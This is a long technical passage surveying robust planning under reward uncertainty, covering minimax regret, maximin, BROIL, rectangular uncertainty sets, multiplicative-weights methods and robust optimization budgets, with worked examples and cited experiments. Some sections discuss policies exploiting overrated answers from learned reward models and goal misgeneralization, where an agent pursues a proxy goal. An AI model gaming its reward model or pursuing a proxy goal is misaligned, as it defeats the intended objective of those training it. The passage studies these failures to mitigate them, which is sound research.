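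Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax regret policy for a polytope of rewards is NP-hard. They also gave a linear program that is practical when only a few policies are nondominated, meaning optimal for at least one reward function in the polytope. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build on this. The adversary's rival is always nondominated, so a program can list these policies once and then solve a small linear program for each, in place of the slow mixed-integer one. How many there are depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. These are averages for problems with 64 states:

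| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often enough. With 256 states and six parameters, a list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%, and each later calculation took under 0.4 seconds. If the list contains a policy within ε of the best for every plausible reward function, the maximum regret of the resulting policy is at most 2ε above the minimum.

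Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, produce the list of nondominated policies faster. Their algorithm computes the region of reward functions for which a policy stays optimal, then crosses each side of that region to find its neighbors. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, so the algorithm is still slow when that number is huge.

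Ordinary planning is fast because it works backward one step at a time. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that regret also splits into steps. Each step contributes the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one, assuming the best possible behavior afterward. This gives an exact and efficient algorithm if the uncertainty about each action is independent of the uncertainty about the others. Reward hypotheses rarely meet that condition, since one unknown lava weight sets the reward of every lava cell.

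### Asking questions to shrink the set

Minimax regret also helps to decide which question to ask. In the running example, A is the best policy under both R1 and R2, and B is best under R3. Asking whether R3 is the true reward function therefore brings the regret to zero whatever the answer, without having to determine which of R1 and R2 is right.

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method does this on a larger scale. The user gives lower and upper limits for the reward of each action in each state, then answers questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" To pick a question, the program multiplies the width of each interval by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes that action in that state. It then sets b to the midpoint of the interval with the largest product, so either answer halves that interval.

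They tested it on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered according to a hidden true reward function. On average, fewer than 100 questions, or two per unknown, brought the maximum regret to zero. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions only proved it. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

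They ran the same procedure with maximin policies, which did much worse under the hidden reward function. More surprisingly, the regret-based procedure also achieved better worst-case values in all but the earliest rounds, even though maximin directly optimizes the worst-case value. The questions asked under maximin did less to narrow down the rewards that mattered.

A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% for maximin's questions. The researchers used the faster approximate program here, but regret under the hidden reward function, which they could measure directly, also fell almost to zero.

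Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), applied the approach to a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The 12 unknown reward parameters included values such as the benefit of finishing the task and the penalty for an intrusive prompt. About 12 questions cut the bound on regret to 20% of its starting level, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. The program kept under 5% of the nondominated policies in memory and updated this selection while waiting for each answer. When it kept the same selection throughout, regret never fell below about 18% of the starting level.

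The simulated users never made a mistake. A real person's wrong answer could remove the true reward function from the set, and later answers would not restore it. The questions are also hard to answer, because people tend to confuse the immediate reward for a step with the value of what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole routes or counts of important events instead.

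Low regret also doesn't mean that the program has learned the reward function. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) observes that a regret bound for one set of possible outcomes generally doesn't transfer to another. The 2009 tests ended with wide intervals, so a robot that has asked enough questions for one map may have to ask more for the next. The method also doesn't guarantee in advance how many questions it will take to reach a given level of regret.

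### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the uncertainty will resolve just before the policy runs, too late to design a new one. A rescue team, for example, can train for only a few plans before it sees which roads are blocked. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) looks for the k policies that minimize the largest regret when someone can pick the best of the k at the last moment. In the running example, preparing both A and B cuts the regret from 3 to 0.

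They tested six kinds of problem, including the maintenance of a machine with uncertain labor and material costs. The second policy always brought the largest reduction in regret, eliminating it in two of the six and reducing it substantially in the others.

Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies and let the environments differ in their dynamics. In this setting, the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 and a finite set of environments. Their proof turns each clause of a logic puzzle into an environment with its own transitions, so a single policy has zero regret only if it solves the puzzle. With shared dynamics and randomized policies, a linear program solves the problem easily for a finite set of reward functions.

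### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is as old as the rule. The choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a policy N, worth (0, 0, 12), or removes B:

| Policy | Largest regret, original menu | With N added | With B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 8 | – |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| N | – | 10 | – |
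| Choice | C | B | A |

Adding N raises the best value under R3 from 4 to 12. This adds 8 to the regret of every existing option under R3 and moves the choice from C to B, even though N itself isn't chosen. Removing B from the original menu moves the choice from C to A, even though B wasn't chosen either. Under the mean or maximin, adding or removing an unchosen option never changes the choice. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no single ranking of the options can represent regret minimization, because the ranking would have to change with the menu. Anderson and Zachary add an example in which pairwise comparisons form a cycle, with each of three options losing to one of the others.

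Anderson and Zachary also prove that if an option is the single best one under at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed new option. In the running example, adding an option worth (20, −5, 0) makes A the minimax regret choice. Britain's electricity grid operator has used minimax regret to choose network projects, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game such a process by submitting artificial options.

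With learned reward models, such an answer can appear without anyone adding it deliberately. Overoptimization pushes a policy toward the highest value achievable under a reward model, and the answer that achieves it may be nonsense that the model overrates. If R3 is a faulty model that gives some nonsense answer 12 points, every sensible policy has a large regret under R3. Measuring regret against an unrestricted optimum therefore gives the most exploitable model the most influence.

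Defenders of minimizing regret can point out that a new policy changes the existing policies' regrets only if it beats all of them under at least one hypothesis. Adding the policy worth (4, 4, −36), which changed the choice under range normalization, leaves those regrets unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker kind of independence as an axiom. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this independence rules out the decoy effect, in which an obviously inferior option makes a similar but better one look attractive.

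They can also deny that N is irrelevant. With N available, choosing C when R3 is true means giving up 10 points instead of 2, so more is at stake under R3 than without N. This is a fair reply if N is a real option, though B is only 2 points better than C under R3 whether or not N exists. The reply fails if N is a sham or an exploit.

Randomizing helps a little. When N is added, an agent that can randomize follows N with probability 0.55 and A with probability 0.45, so it at least uses the new policy. But its choice can still depend on a policy it would never follow. Adding a policy worth (−1000, −1000, 5) to the original menu moves the choice from the mixture of A and C to C alone, even though the added policy gets no probability.

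The alternatives also have faults. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind several rules, drawing on work by the economist Jörg Stoye. Maximin doesn't depend on the menu, but it violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, shouldn't reverse the preference between them. Maximin prefers B to C. But if a coin flip decides whether the agent follows its chosen policy or one worth (0, 0, 8), choosing B gives (2, 2, 6) and choosing C gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), so maximin switches to C. Minimax regret doesn't switch, because applying the same coin flip to every option halves all the regrets and keeps their order. Anderson and Zachary show that if a continuous rule based on regrets never rewards higher regret and is independent of irrelevant options, it amounts to minimizing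 a weighted mean of the costs, with some set of probabilities as the weights.

A more practical response is to change what the rule compares a policy with. Anderson and Zachary consider using the median value of the available options instead of the best value. Adding one extreme option moves the median less than the maximum, and their manipulation result no longer holds. In the running example, the median rule picks C both with and without N. The rule suits a planner comparing a dozen projects, but in a planning problem with billions of policies, the median would depend on how one counts them.

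### Regret against a demonstrator

Comparing every policy with one fixed policy makes the comparison independent of which other policies are available, because new options don't change the fixed policy's value. Brown and colleagues use the demonstrator's policy as the fixed one. This version of BROIL combines the differences between a policy's value and the demonstrator's under each reward hypothesis, instead of combining the policy's values themselves. The baseline requires only the demonstrator's average feature counts, so the program doesn't have to find the optimal policy under every hypothesis.

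The result can differ from both maximin and minimax regret. Suppose a robot can reach an exit either by a detour across six white cells or by a shortcut across two white cells and a red one. The demonstrator started elsewhere and crossed six white cells.

| | White −3, red −4 | White −1, red −10 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of detour | −18 | −6 | −18 |
| Value of shortcut | −10 | −12 | −12 |
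| Detour minus demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut minus demonstrator | 8 | −6 | −6 |

Maximin takes the shortcut because the detour's return would be very low if white cells carry a large penalty. Minimax regret also takes the shortcut, whose largest regret is 6, compared with 8 for the detour. But the demonstrator accepted the white-cell penalty too, so it cancels in the margins, and the rule based on margins takes the detour.

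Brown and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on a small grid of red and white cells. The single demonstration headed for the exit on white cells only and never visited the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produced 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration, and the researchers set CVaR to average over the worst 5%. With no weight on the mean, the version based on plain values cut through a red cell, while the version based on margins avoided red. As they gave the mean more weight, the margin-based version also began to take shortcuts.

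Both versions clearly outperformed two older methods, a worst-case method called LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk. These older methods try to match the demonstrator's feature counts, which made their policies so random that they sometimes wandered before leaving. Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the same kind of sampled reward functions that BROIL had optimized for, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the inference is wrong.

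Which version is better depends on how much the demonstrator knew. A demonstrator who avoided red for a good reason protects the robot in a way that no statistic of the hypotheses would, but one who avoided it out of habit makes the robot miss a shortcut. A policy can also easily outperform a poor demonstrator, and the margin puts no limit on how much better another policy could have been.

### Regret across training situations

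Minimizing regret can also help when the reward function is right but training rarely distinguishes the intended goal from another one. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may keep running to the corner after the cheese has moved, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) minimizes the largest regret over mazes instead of over reward hypotheses.

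They first prove that training on the average maze can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 1% of the training mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce that policy. Minimax regret prevents this because an adversary choosing the mazes would choose ones where the cheese isn't in the corner. Any policy within ε of the minimax regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of mazes it meets later.

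This guarantee is much stronger than any available when the true reward function is hidden. The mouse can see the maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. An agent that can't see which of R1, R2 and R3 is true has a worst-case regret of at least 2.4. Maximin wouldn't give the same protection, because if some mazes offer little reward under any policy, the adversary can concentrate on those and never penalize pursuing the wrong goal, much as the disaster scenario determined the planners' decision.

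The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the policy learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods collect high-regret mazes and train on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, the policy learned the right goal at 1% with all of these methods. The strongest method, which also edits mazes to make new ones, was robust in every world at every share tested above zero.

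But that method relied on a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible return in each maze. Without it, the program has to estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return. In the world where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the mazes that mattered. The regret estimates were therefore too low, the adversary chose the wrong mazes, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes where the goals conflict, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written reward function may be wrong there.

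## Taking the worst case per step, per answer or per policy

In maximin, an adversary picks the worst reward function in the set. A full definition must also specify whether the adversary picks once for the whole policy, or again for every answer or every step, because these are different problems and can have different solutions.

### Where to take the minimum

Suppose a robot can stand still and earn 0, or follow a path with two steps:

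| | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Whole path | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The path is worth 2 under both hypotheses, so a robot that compares whole paths takes it. A robot that uses the minimum reward at each step counts −1 twice and scores the path at −2, a value it has under neither hypothesis, so the robot stands still.

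Taking the worst case per answer can also miss a policy with a higher worst-case average. Suppose two reward models give one answer scores of 4 and 0, a second answer 0 and 4, and a safe answer 1 and 1. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1, so taking the minimum for each answer selects the safe one. But a policy that gives the first two answers equally often has an average score of 2 under both models.

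For any policy,

E[ minᵢ rᵢ(x, y) ] ≤ minᵢ E[ rᵢ(x, y) ].

The left side takes the minimum for each answer and then averages over answers, while the right side averages first. An answer's lowest score is never above any one model's score, so the average of these lowest scores can't be above any one model's average. The two sides are equal if the same model gives the lowest score to every answer. The soft minimum, CVaR and the variance penalty obey the same inequality, so applying any of them to single answers is at least as cautious as applying it to a policy's average scores.

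Language-model ensembles normally use the per-answer form. Each model scores the answer, and the lowest score becomes the reward. The minimum is itself a reward function, so the rest of the training procedure stays the same. The method of Fisch and colleagues is an exception because it compares a policy's average margin over a baseline under each model.

The per-policy form needs little extra computation. A developer can average each model's scores over a batch of answers, find the model with the lowest average, and train on that model's scores for the next step. The batch has to be large, though, because by the inequality above, the lowest average in a small batch tends to be below the lowest average over all the policy's answers. With a batch of one answer, this is the per-answer form.

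If one of the reward models is correct about everything, the per-policy minimum is the true worst case. But each model may be right about some answers and wrong about others, and then the policy could do worse than that minimum. In the example, the second model could be right about the first answer and the first model about the second. Both answers and the mixture would then be worth 0, and the safe answer would be best. Learned reward models probably do make errors on different answers, which is a good reason to use the per-answer minimum even though it is more conservative.

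### Rectangular sets

In research on robust Markov decision processes, which are planning problems with uncertain rewards or dynamics, the adversary's freedom to choose again is called rectangularity. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state never restricts its choice at another, so the whole set is the Cartesian product of a separate set for each state. It is sa-rectangular if the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent, so the product is over a separate set for each state and action.

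The set in the path example contains only two reward functions, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so it isn't rectangular. The smallest rectangular set that includes both also contains (3, 3) and (−1, −1). Under (−1, −1) the path is worth −2, the same value you get by taking the minimum at each step.

*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds in general. Planning one step at a time finds the worst-case value for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original set. That set can be far larger because it includes every state-by-state combination, so two reward functions that differ at each of 20 states become more than a million. The added reward functions make the policy too cautious when one of the original functions gives the lowest reward in some states and another does in others, but they do no harm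 if a single function is the worst everywhere, as when the only unknown is the size of the penalty for lava.

Planners accept rectangular sets because they allow dynamic programming, which works backward from later states to earlier ones. The value of a state s satisfies

v(s) = max over π, min over r in R_s, of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ],

where R_s is the set of possible rewards at s and P gives the probability of each next state. A program can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. The minimum at s involves only the rewards at s, so the program can solve each state separately.

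*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of what goes wrong without rectangularity. The agent takes a single action, and the rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In state 1, the better action earns 1 − t. In state 2, the agent can safely earn 0 or take a gamble that earns 2t − 1, which is high when the reward in state 1 is low. An agent that always starts in state 2 should play safe. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should gamble half the time in state 2. Its expected reward is then ¼ whatever t is, whereas always playing safe would earn 0 if t = 1.

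So the best action in state 2 depends on what might have happened in state 1, and a planner that solves each state separately can't find it. The agent must also commit to the per-policy solution in advance, because if it recalculated the worst case after reaching state 2, it would abandon the gamble.

When the dynamics are uncertain, there is little alternative to rectangular sets. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that only rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming for every possible reward function. With non-rectangular sets, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle. Changing the reward function doesn't change how often a fixed policy visits each state, so the policy's value is linear in the rewards, and methods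 other than dynamic programming can find the per-policy solution directly.

Letting the adversary change its choice over time matters less than letting it choose separately for each state. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes how Iyengar (2005) distinguished a static adversary, which must make the same choice whenever the agent repeats an action in a given state, from a dynamic adversary, which can choose again each time. Iyengar showed that against an agent with a fixed stationary policy, the dynamic adversary does best by never changing its choice. His result concerns uncertain dynamics in sa-rectangular sets. The same holds for uncertain rewards because the lowest possible reward for an action in a given state is the same on every visit.

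Gadot and colleagues also describe a set that ties the states together. They start from one estimated reward function and allow any other within a distance α of it, measured across all states and actions at once. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the worst-case value of a policy is

V_estimate(π) − α √( Σ u(s, a)² ),

where u(s, a) is the visit count for action a in state s. The adversary has one budget and spends most of it on the actions that the agent takes most often, so a policy loses less by spreading its visits. If an agent's visits add up to 10, concentrating them on one state and action costs 10α, while spreading them evenly over four costs 5α. If the adversary could lower every reward by α independently, both policies would lose 10α.

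In a small test problem, Gadot and colleagues compared this single budget with a separate budget for each state. They sampled 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution with correlations that the agent didn't know about. For a range of budgets, they averaged each policy's return over the worst 5% of these functions. The single budget gave better results and was less sensitive to the choice of α. A single budget should help in a problem like this, because the test rewards were correlated by design.

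Taking the worst case at each stage is also a problem for regret. Regan and Boutilier avoid it because setting the rewards independently at each stage gives the adversary "too much power".

### Why the per-step minimum did better in Lavaland

Before their main tests on Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used reward functions sampled from the posterior to compare the per-step minimum with a minimum over whole routes. They found the per-step minimum "substantially more robust", despite its extra caution.

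They suggest that the reason is the sampling. Taking the minimum at each step can keep the robot away from several unfamiliar kinds of terrain as long as each kind is bad in at least one sample, whereas taking it over the whole route requires a single sample in which all of them are bad.

The difference can be large. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains each have an independent 10% chance of being very bad in any one sample. Among 20 samples, there is a 77% chance that each terrain is very bad in at least one, but only an 18% chance that both are very bad in the same one. A robot planning whole routes would therefore often have no sample in which a route across both terrains is as bad as it could be.

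On this explanation, the per-step minimum helps by adding combinations that the sample missed, so a much larger sample would reduce the advantage. The count of lava entries also leaves out what the robot loses by avoiding harmless terrain. The result supports per-step caution when samples are few and mistakes do great harm, but it doesn't show that the per-step minimum is better when the set is complete.

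### A linear program for the whole policy

For a finite set of reward functions and known dynamics, a linear program finds the per-policy maximin solution. It chooses the visit counts u and a number t, which is a floor under the policy's value:

- Maximize t.
- For every hypothesis, t ≤ Rᵢ·u.
- The visit counts must satisfy the same constraints as in BROIL's linear program.

The set doesn't need to be rectangular. If it is a polytope, written as all r with Cr ≤ d, the program can replace the worst-case value with an equivalent maximization:

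min over r of r·u = max over z ≥ 0 of −d·z, subject to Cᵀz = −u.

The variables z measure how much each limit on the rewards affects the worst case. Since both levels of the problem are now maximizations, they combine into one linear program.

### The multiplicative-weights game

Linear programs become slow or unusable when the problem is very large. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give a method that needs only an ordinary planner for one reward function at a time. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known reward functions, and treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights. In its pure maximin form, the method works as follows:

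1. Give each of the k reward functions a weight of 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the weighted average of the reward functions.
3. Compute the policy's value under each reward function, and rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1. Call the results gᵢ.
4. Multiply the weight of each reward function by b raised to the power gᵢ, where b = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
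5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T policies. The final policy picks one of them at random at the start and follows it throughout.

Because b is below 1, the better the latest policy does under a reward function, the more weight that function loses. The next policy is therefore optimized with more weight on the reward functions under which earlier policies did poorly.

In the earlier example, the two answers with scores (4, 0) and (0, 4) tie when the models have equal weights. If the planner picks the first answer and b = 0.8, the first model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and rescaling makes the weights 0.44 and 0.56. The second answer now has the higher weighted score, 2.22 against 1.78, so the planner picks it, and the weights become equal again. The planner keeps alternating, so the final policy gives each answer half the time. The caution comes from averaging over rounds, since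 the answer picked in any single round scores 0 under one of the models.

If the planner is exact and every reward lies between −1 and 1, the final policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible when the number of rounds, T, is at least 81 ln k / (2ε²(1 − γ)²). This number grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from 10 reward functions to 1,000 triples it. It grows much faster as ε shrinks, and halving ε quadruples it. With γ = 0.9, k = 10 and ε = 1, on a scale where values run from −10 to 10, the formula gives over 9,000 rounds.

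Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of the T policies meets the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the true reward function, so this is little help to someone who doesn't know that function. In the example, each answer alone is worth 0 under one of the models.

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) solve this by turning the mixture into a single policy with the same value. They average the visit counts of the T policies and set the probability of each action in a state in proportion to its average count. If one policy visits a state nine times and always turns left there, and another visits it once and turns right, the combined policy should turn left 90% of the time. Averaging the action probabilities directly would give 50%.

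The game was originally designed to learn from a demonstrator by maximizing the lowest margin over the demonstrator's value. Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with separate reward functions for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, causing 2.23 collisions per second. An older method that matches the demonstrator's feature counts copied this behavior exactly. The game produced a policy that drove at medium speed, never collided and never left the road, both with this demonstrator and with none.

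### Speed and ties

Syed and colleagues compared the game with their linear program, LPAL, on grid worlds where each reward function covers one region. The times below are the seconds each method took to reach 95% of the demonstrator's value on a desktop computer of the time. The game's planner used either value iteration or policy iteration, two standard forms of dynamic programming.

| Grid | Reward functions | Game, value iteration | Game, policy iteration | Linear program |
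|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear program was faster every time, but its policies were worse when the demonstrator performed poorly. In a driving test with three such demonstrators, Syed and colleagues drew the true weights at random 10,000 times. The game's policies had average values of 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74, compared with 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12 for the linear program's.

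Both methods have the same worst-case guarantee, and the researchers suggest that the difference comes from ties. Many policies can share the best worst-case value, and the linear program returns one of them regardless of how well it does otherwise. In the simulator, avoiding a collision earns ½ per step, and so does driving at the slowest speed. Without a demonstrator, safe driving at the slowest speed then has the same worst-case value as safe driving at medium speed. The game keeps some weight on every reward function, so safe driving at medium speed still scores higher in its planner. Adding a little of the mean to the linear program's objective, as BROIL does, would also break such ties.

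### Policy gradients

PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient method of Javed and colleagues that improves a BROIL policy in small steps, takes the worst case over whole policies. It averages the returns under each hypothesis before deciding which hypotheses are in the bad tail. Hypothesis i gets the weight

pᵢ [ λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) ] if Vᵢ(π) ≤ c, and pᵢλ otherwise,

where c is the CVaR cutoff.

In one test, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing gray ground. Crossing was worth +5 on average, but it had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With λ near 1, the robot went straight across, at 0.45 it partly avoided the gray ground, and at low values it went almost entirely around. Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. The policy for λ = 0 did worse than the policy for λ = 0.2, even in the worst cases, which λ = 0 was supposed to improve. Replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure (another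 name for the soft minimum) gave similar results.

The most informative test is TrashBot, in which a robot should collect trash from white ground and stay off the gray border. A person supplied just three comparisons between demonstrations. The researchers used Bayesian inference to get a distribution over reward functions from these comparisons, and trained one policy on the mean of that distribution and another with PG-BROIL.

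| Method | Trash collected | Steps on gray ground |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the same distribution | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Single best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Copying the preferred demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Caution made this robot more active. The mean reward gave staying on white ground about as much weight as picking up trash, so the robot could earn reward without collecting any. But many of the hypotheses gave white ground a negative weight, and the robot could do well under those only by collecting trash.

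PG-BROIL also did best on two other tasks. In a robot arm task, the demonstrations never entered one region, so the reward there was unknown. The arm spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region under PG-BROIL, compared with 13.5 when the policy was optimized for the mean reward. It also spent slightly more time at its target under PG-BROIL. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. These results used λ values of 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for Boxing. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the λ that worked best, which a designer could not identify without knowing the true reward.

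### The least favorable weighting

Von Neumann's minimax theorem connects the per-policy minimum to the mean. Let q be a set of weights on the hypotheses that sum to one. If the agent can randomize, then

max over π, min over q, of Σ qᵢVᵢ(π) = min over q, max over π, of Σ qᵢVᵢ(π).

The left side is the maximin value, because the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst hypothesis. On the right, the adversary chooses the weights first, and the agent then finds the best policy for the weighted average reward. The adversary's best choice, q*, is the least favorable weighting, and v is the common value of the two sides.

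A maximin policy is worth at least v under every hypothesis, so its average under q* is at least v. No policy has an average above v under q*, so the maximin policy's average is exactly v and the policy is optimal for the average reward Σ qᵢ*Rᵢ. It must also be worth exactly v under every hypothesis with positive weight.

So a per-policy maximin agent acts like an agent that believes the probabilities q* and maximizes the mean reward, except that q* depends on which policies are available, not on evidence about which hypothesis is true. A policy can also maximize the average reward under q* without being maximin. For the two answers with scores (4, 0) and (0, 4), the least favorable weights are ½ and ½. Either answer alone is optimal under those weights, but only the even mixture is worth 2 under both models.

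The per-answer minimum has no such connection to the original set. Maximizing it selects the safe answer, worth 1, which is not the best answer under any weighting of the two models. If the first model has weight q, the other two answers average 4q and 4(1 − q), and the larger of these is always at least 2.

These results assume that the agent can't see the rewards it earns. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers two actions and two reward functions, each of which gives 1 for a different action and 0 for the other. With γ = 0.9, choosing between the actions with equal probability at every step has a value of 5. An agent that saw its first reward would know which function was true and could choose correctly from then on, which raises the value to 9.5. But if the set also includes every mixture of the two functions, the adversary can pick the equal mixture. Both actions then earn ½, so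 the agent learns nothing from the first reward and the value is 5 again.

The least favorable weighting is also a useful check on a maximin policy. A linear-programming solver returns it with the solution, as the dual values of the constraints t ≤ Rᵢ·u, and in the multiplicative-weights game the average of the weights over the rounds approaches it. In the running example, maximin picks policy B. Putting all the weight on R3 is least favorable, and so is putting 0.4 on R1 and 0.6 on R3, which makes all three policies average 4. R3 has most of the weight in both weightings, so a designer who doubts R3 should examine it before accepting B.

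## How wide to make the set, and what caution costs

A wider set of reward functions makes a worst-case policy more cautious, so a designer has to decide how wide to make the set. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as what to stock and how to schedule work, have measured this trade-off since the 1970s. They usually study uncertain costs or demands, but much of the arithmetic applies to rewards too.

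### The price of robustness

Suppose a plan depends on the sum of 100 quantities, each of which could be up to 1 unit worse than estimated. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed planning as if every quantity took its worst value at once. The plan then needs a safety margin of 100 units and can never fall short.

In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski replaced this box of possible errors with an ellipsoid, which excludes the corners, where all the errors are near their largest at once. If the largest possible errors are d₁, …, dₙ, the margin becomes Ω√(d₁² + … + dₙ²), where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) shows that if the errors are independent, bounded and symmetric around zero, this margin is large enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 3 and 100 errors of at most 1 unit each, the margin is 30 units and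 the chance that it is too small is at most 1.1%.

An ellipsoid turns a linear program into a harder kind of problem. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim avoided this with a budget Γ. Their plan withstands any Γ of the n quantities taking their worst values while the rest match their estimates. For equal errors of 1 unit the margin is simply Γ, and the chance of failure is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With n = 100:

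| Γ | Margin as a share of full protection | Chance of failure, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 61% |
| 20 | 20% | 14% |
| 30 | 30% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 40% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

The bound is loose. If each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total exceeds 30 only about 0.1% of the time.

Bertsimas and Sim tried the budget on a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a limit. Full protection reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduced it by only 1.5% and kept the chance of an overload below 0.6%.

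A budget allows a smaller margin because errors cancel out, so the reduction grows with the number of errors. Keeping the bound at 1.1% takes a margin of 3√n for n equal errors, which is 3% of full protection for 10,000 errors, 30% for 100 and 95% for 10. For five errors, the formula gives a margin larger than full protection, so a budget provides no reduction.

Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones. If all 100 errors always have the same sign, the total is +100 half the time, which exceeds a margin of 30. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair raises the standard deviation of the total from 10 to 33, and the margin then fails about 18% of the time if the total is roughly normal. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors. Optimization also favors answers that a reward model overrates, so the errors on the chosen answers are not symmetric around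 zero. A designer can therefore use the idea of a budget for reward errors but can't rely on the 1.1% figure.

### Ambiguity sets and their radius

Distributionally robust optimization guards against wrong probabilities instead of wrong quantities. The planner maximizes the average reward under the worst probability distribution in an ambiguity set. The designer's definition of that set determines which distributions the adversary can choose.

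A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, whatever its shape, so planning against it can require a lot of caution. A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation has to set a level about 10 standard deviations below the mean to be 99% sure of staying above it. For a normal distribution, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough.

A φ-divergence set contains the distributions q for which Σ pᵢφ(qᵢ/pᵢ) is small, where p is the designer's distribution and φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Taking φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the KL divergence behind the soft minimum, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. The adversary can only reweight hypotheses to which p gives some probability, so it cannot penalize lava if none of those hypotheses does.

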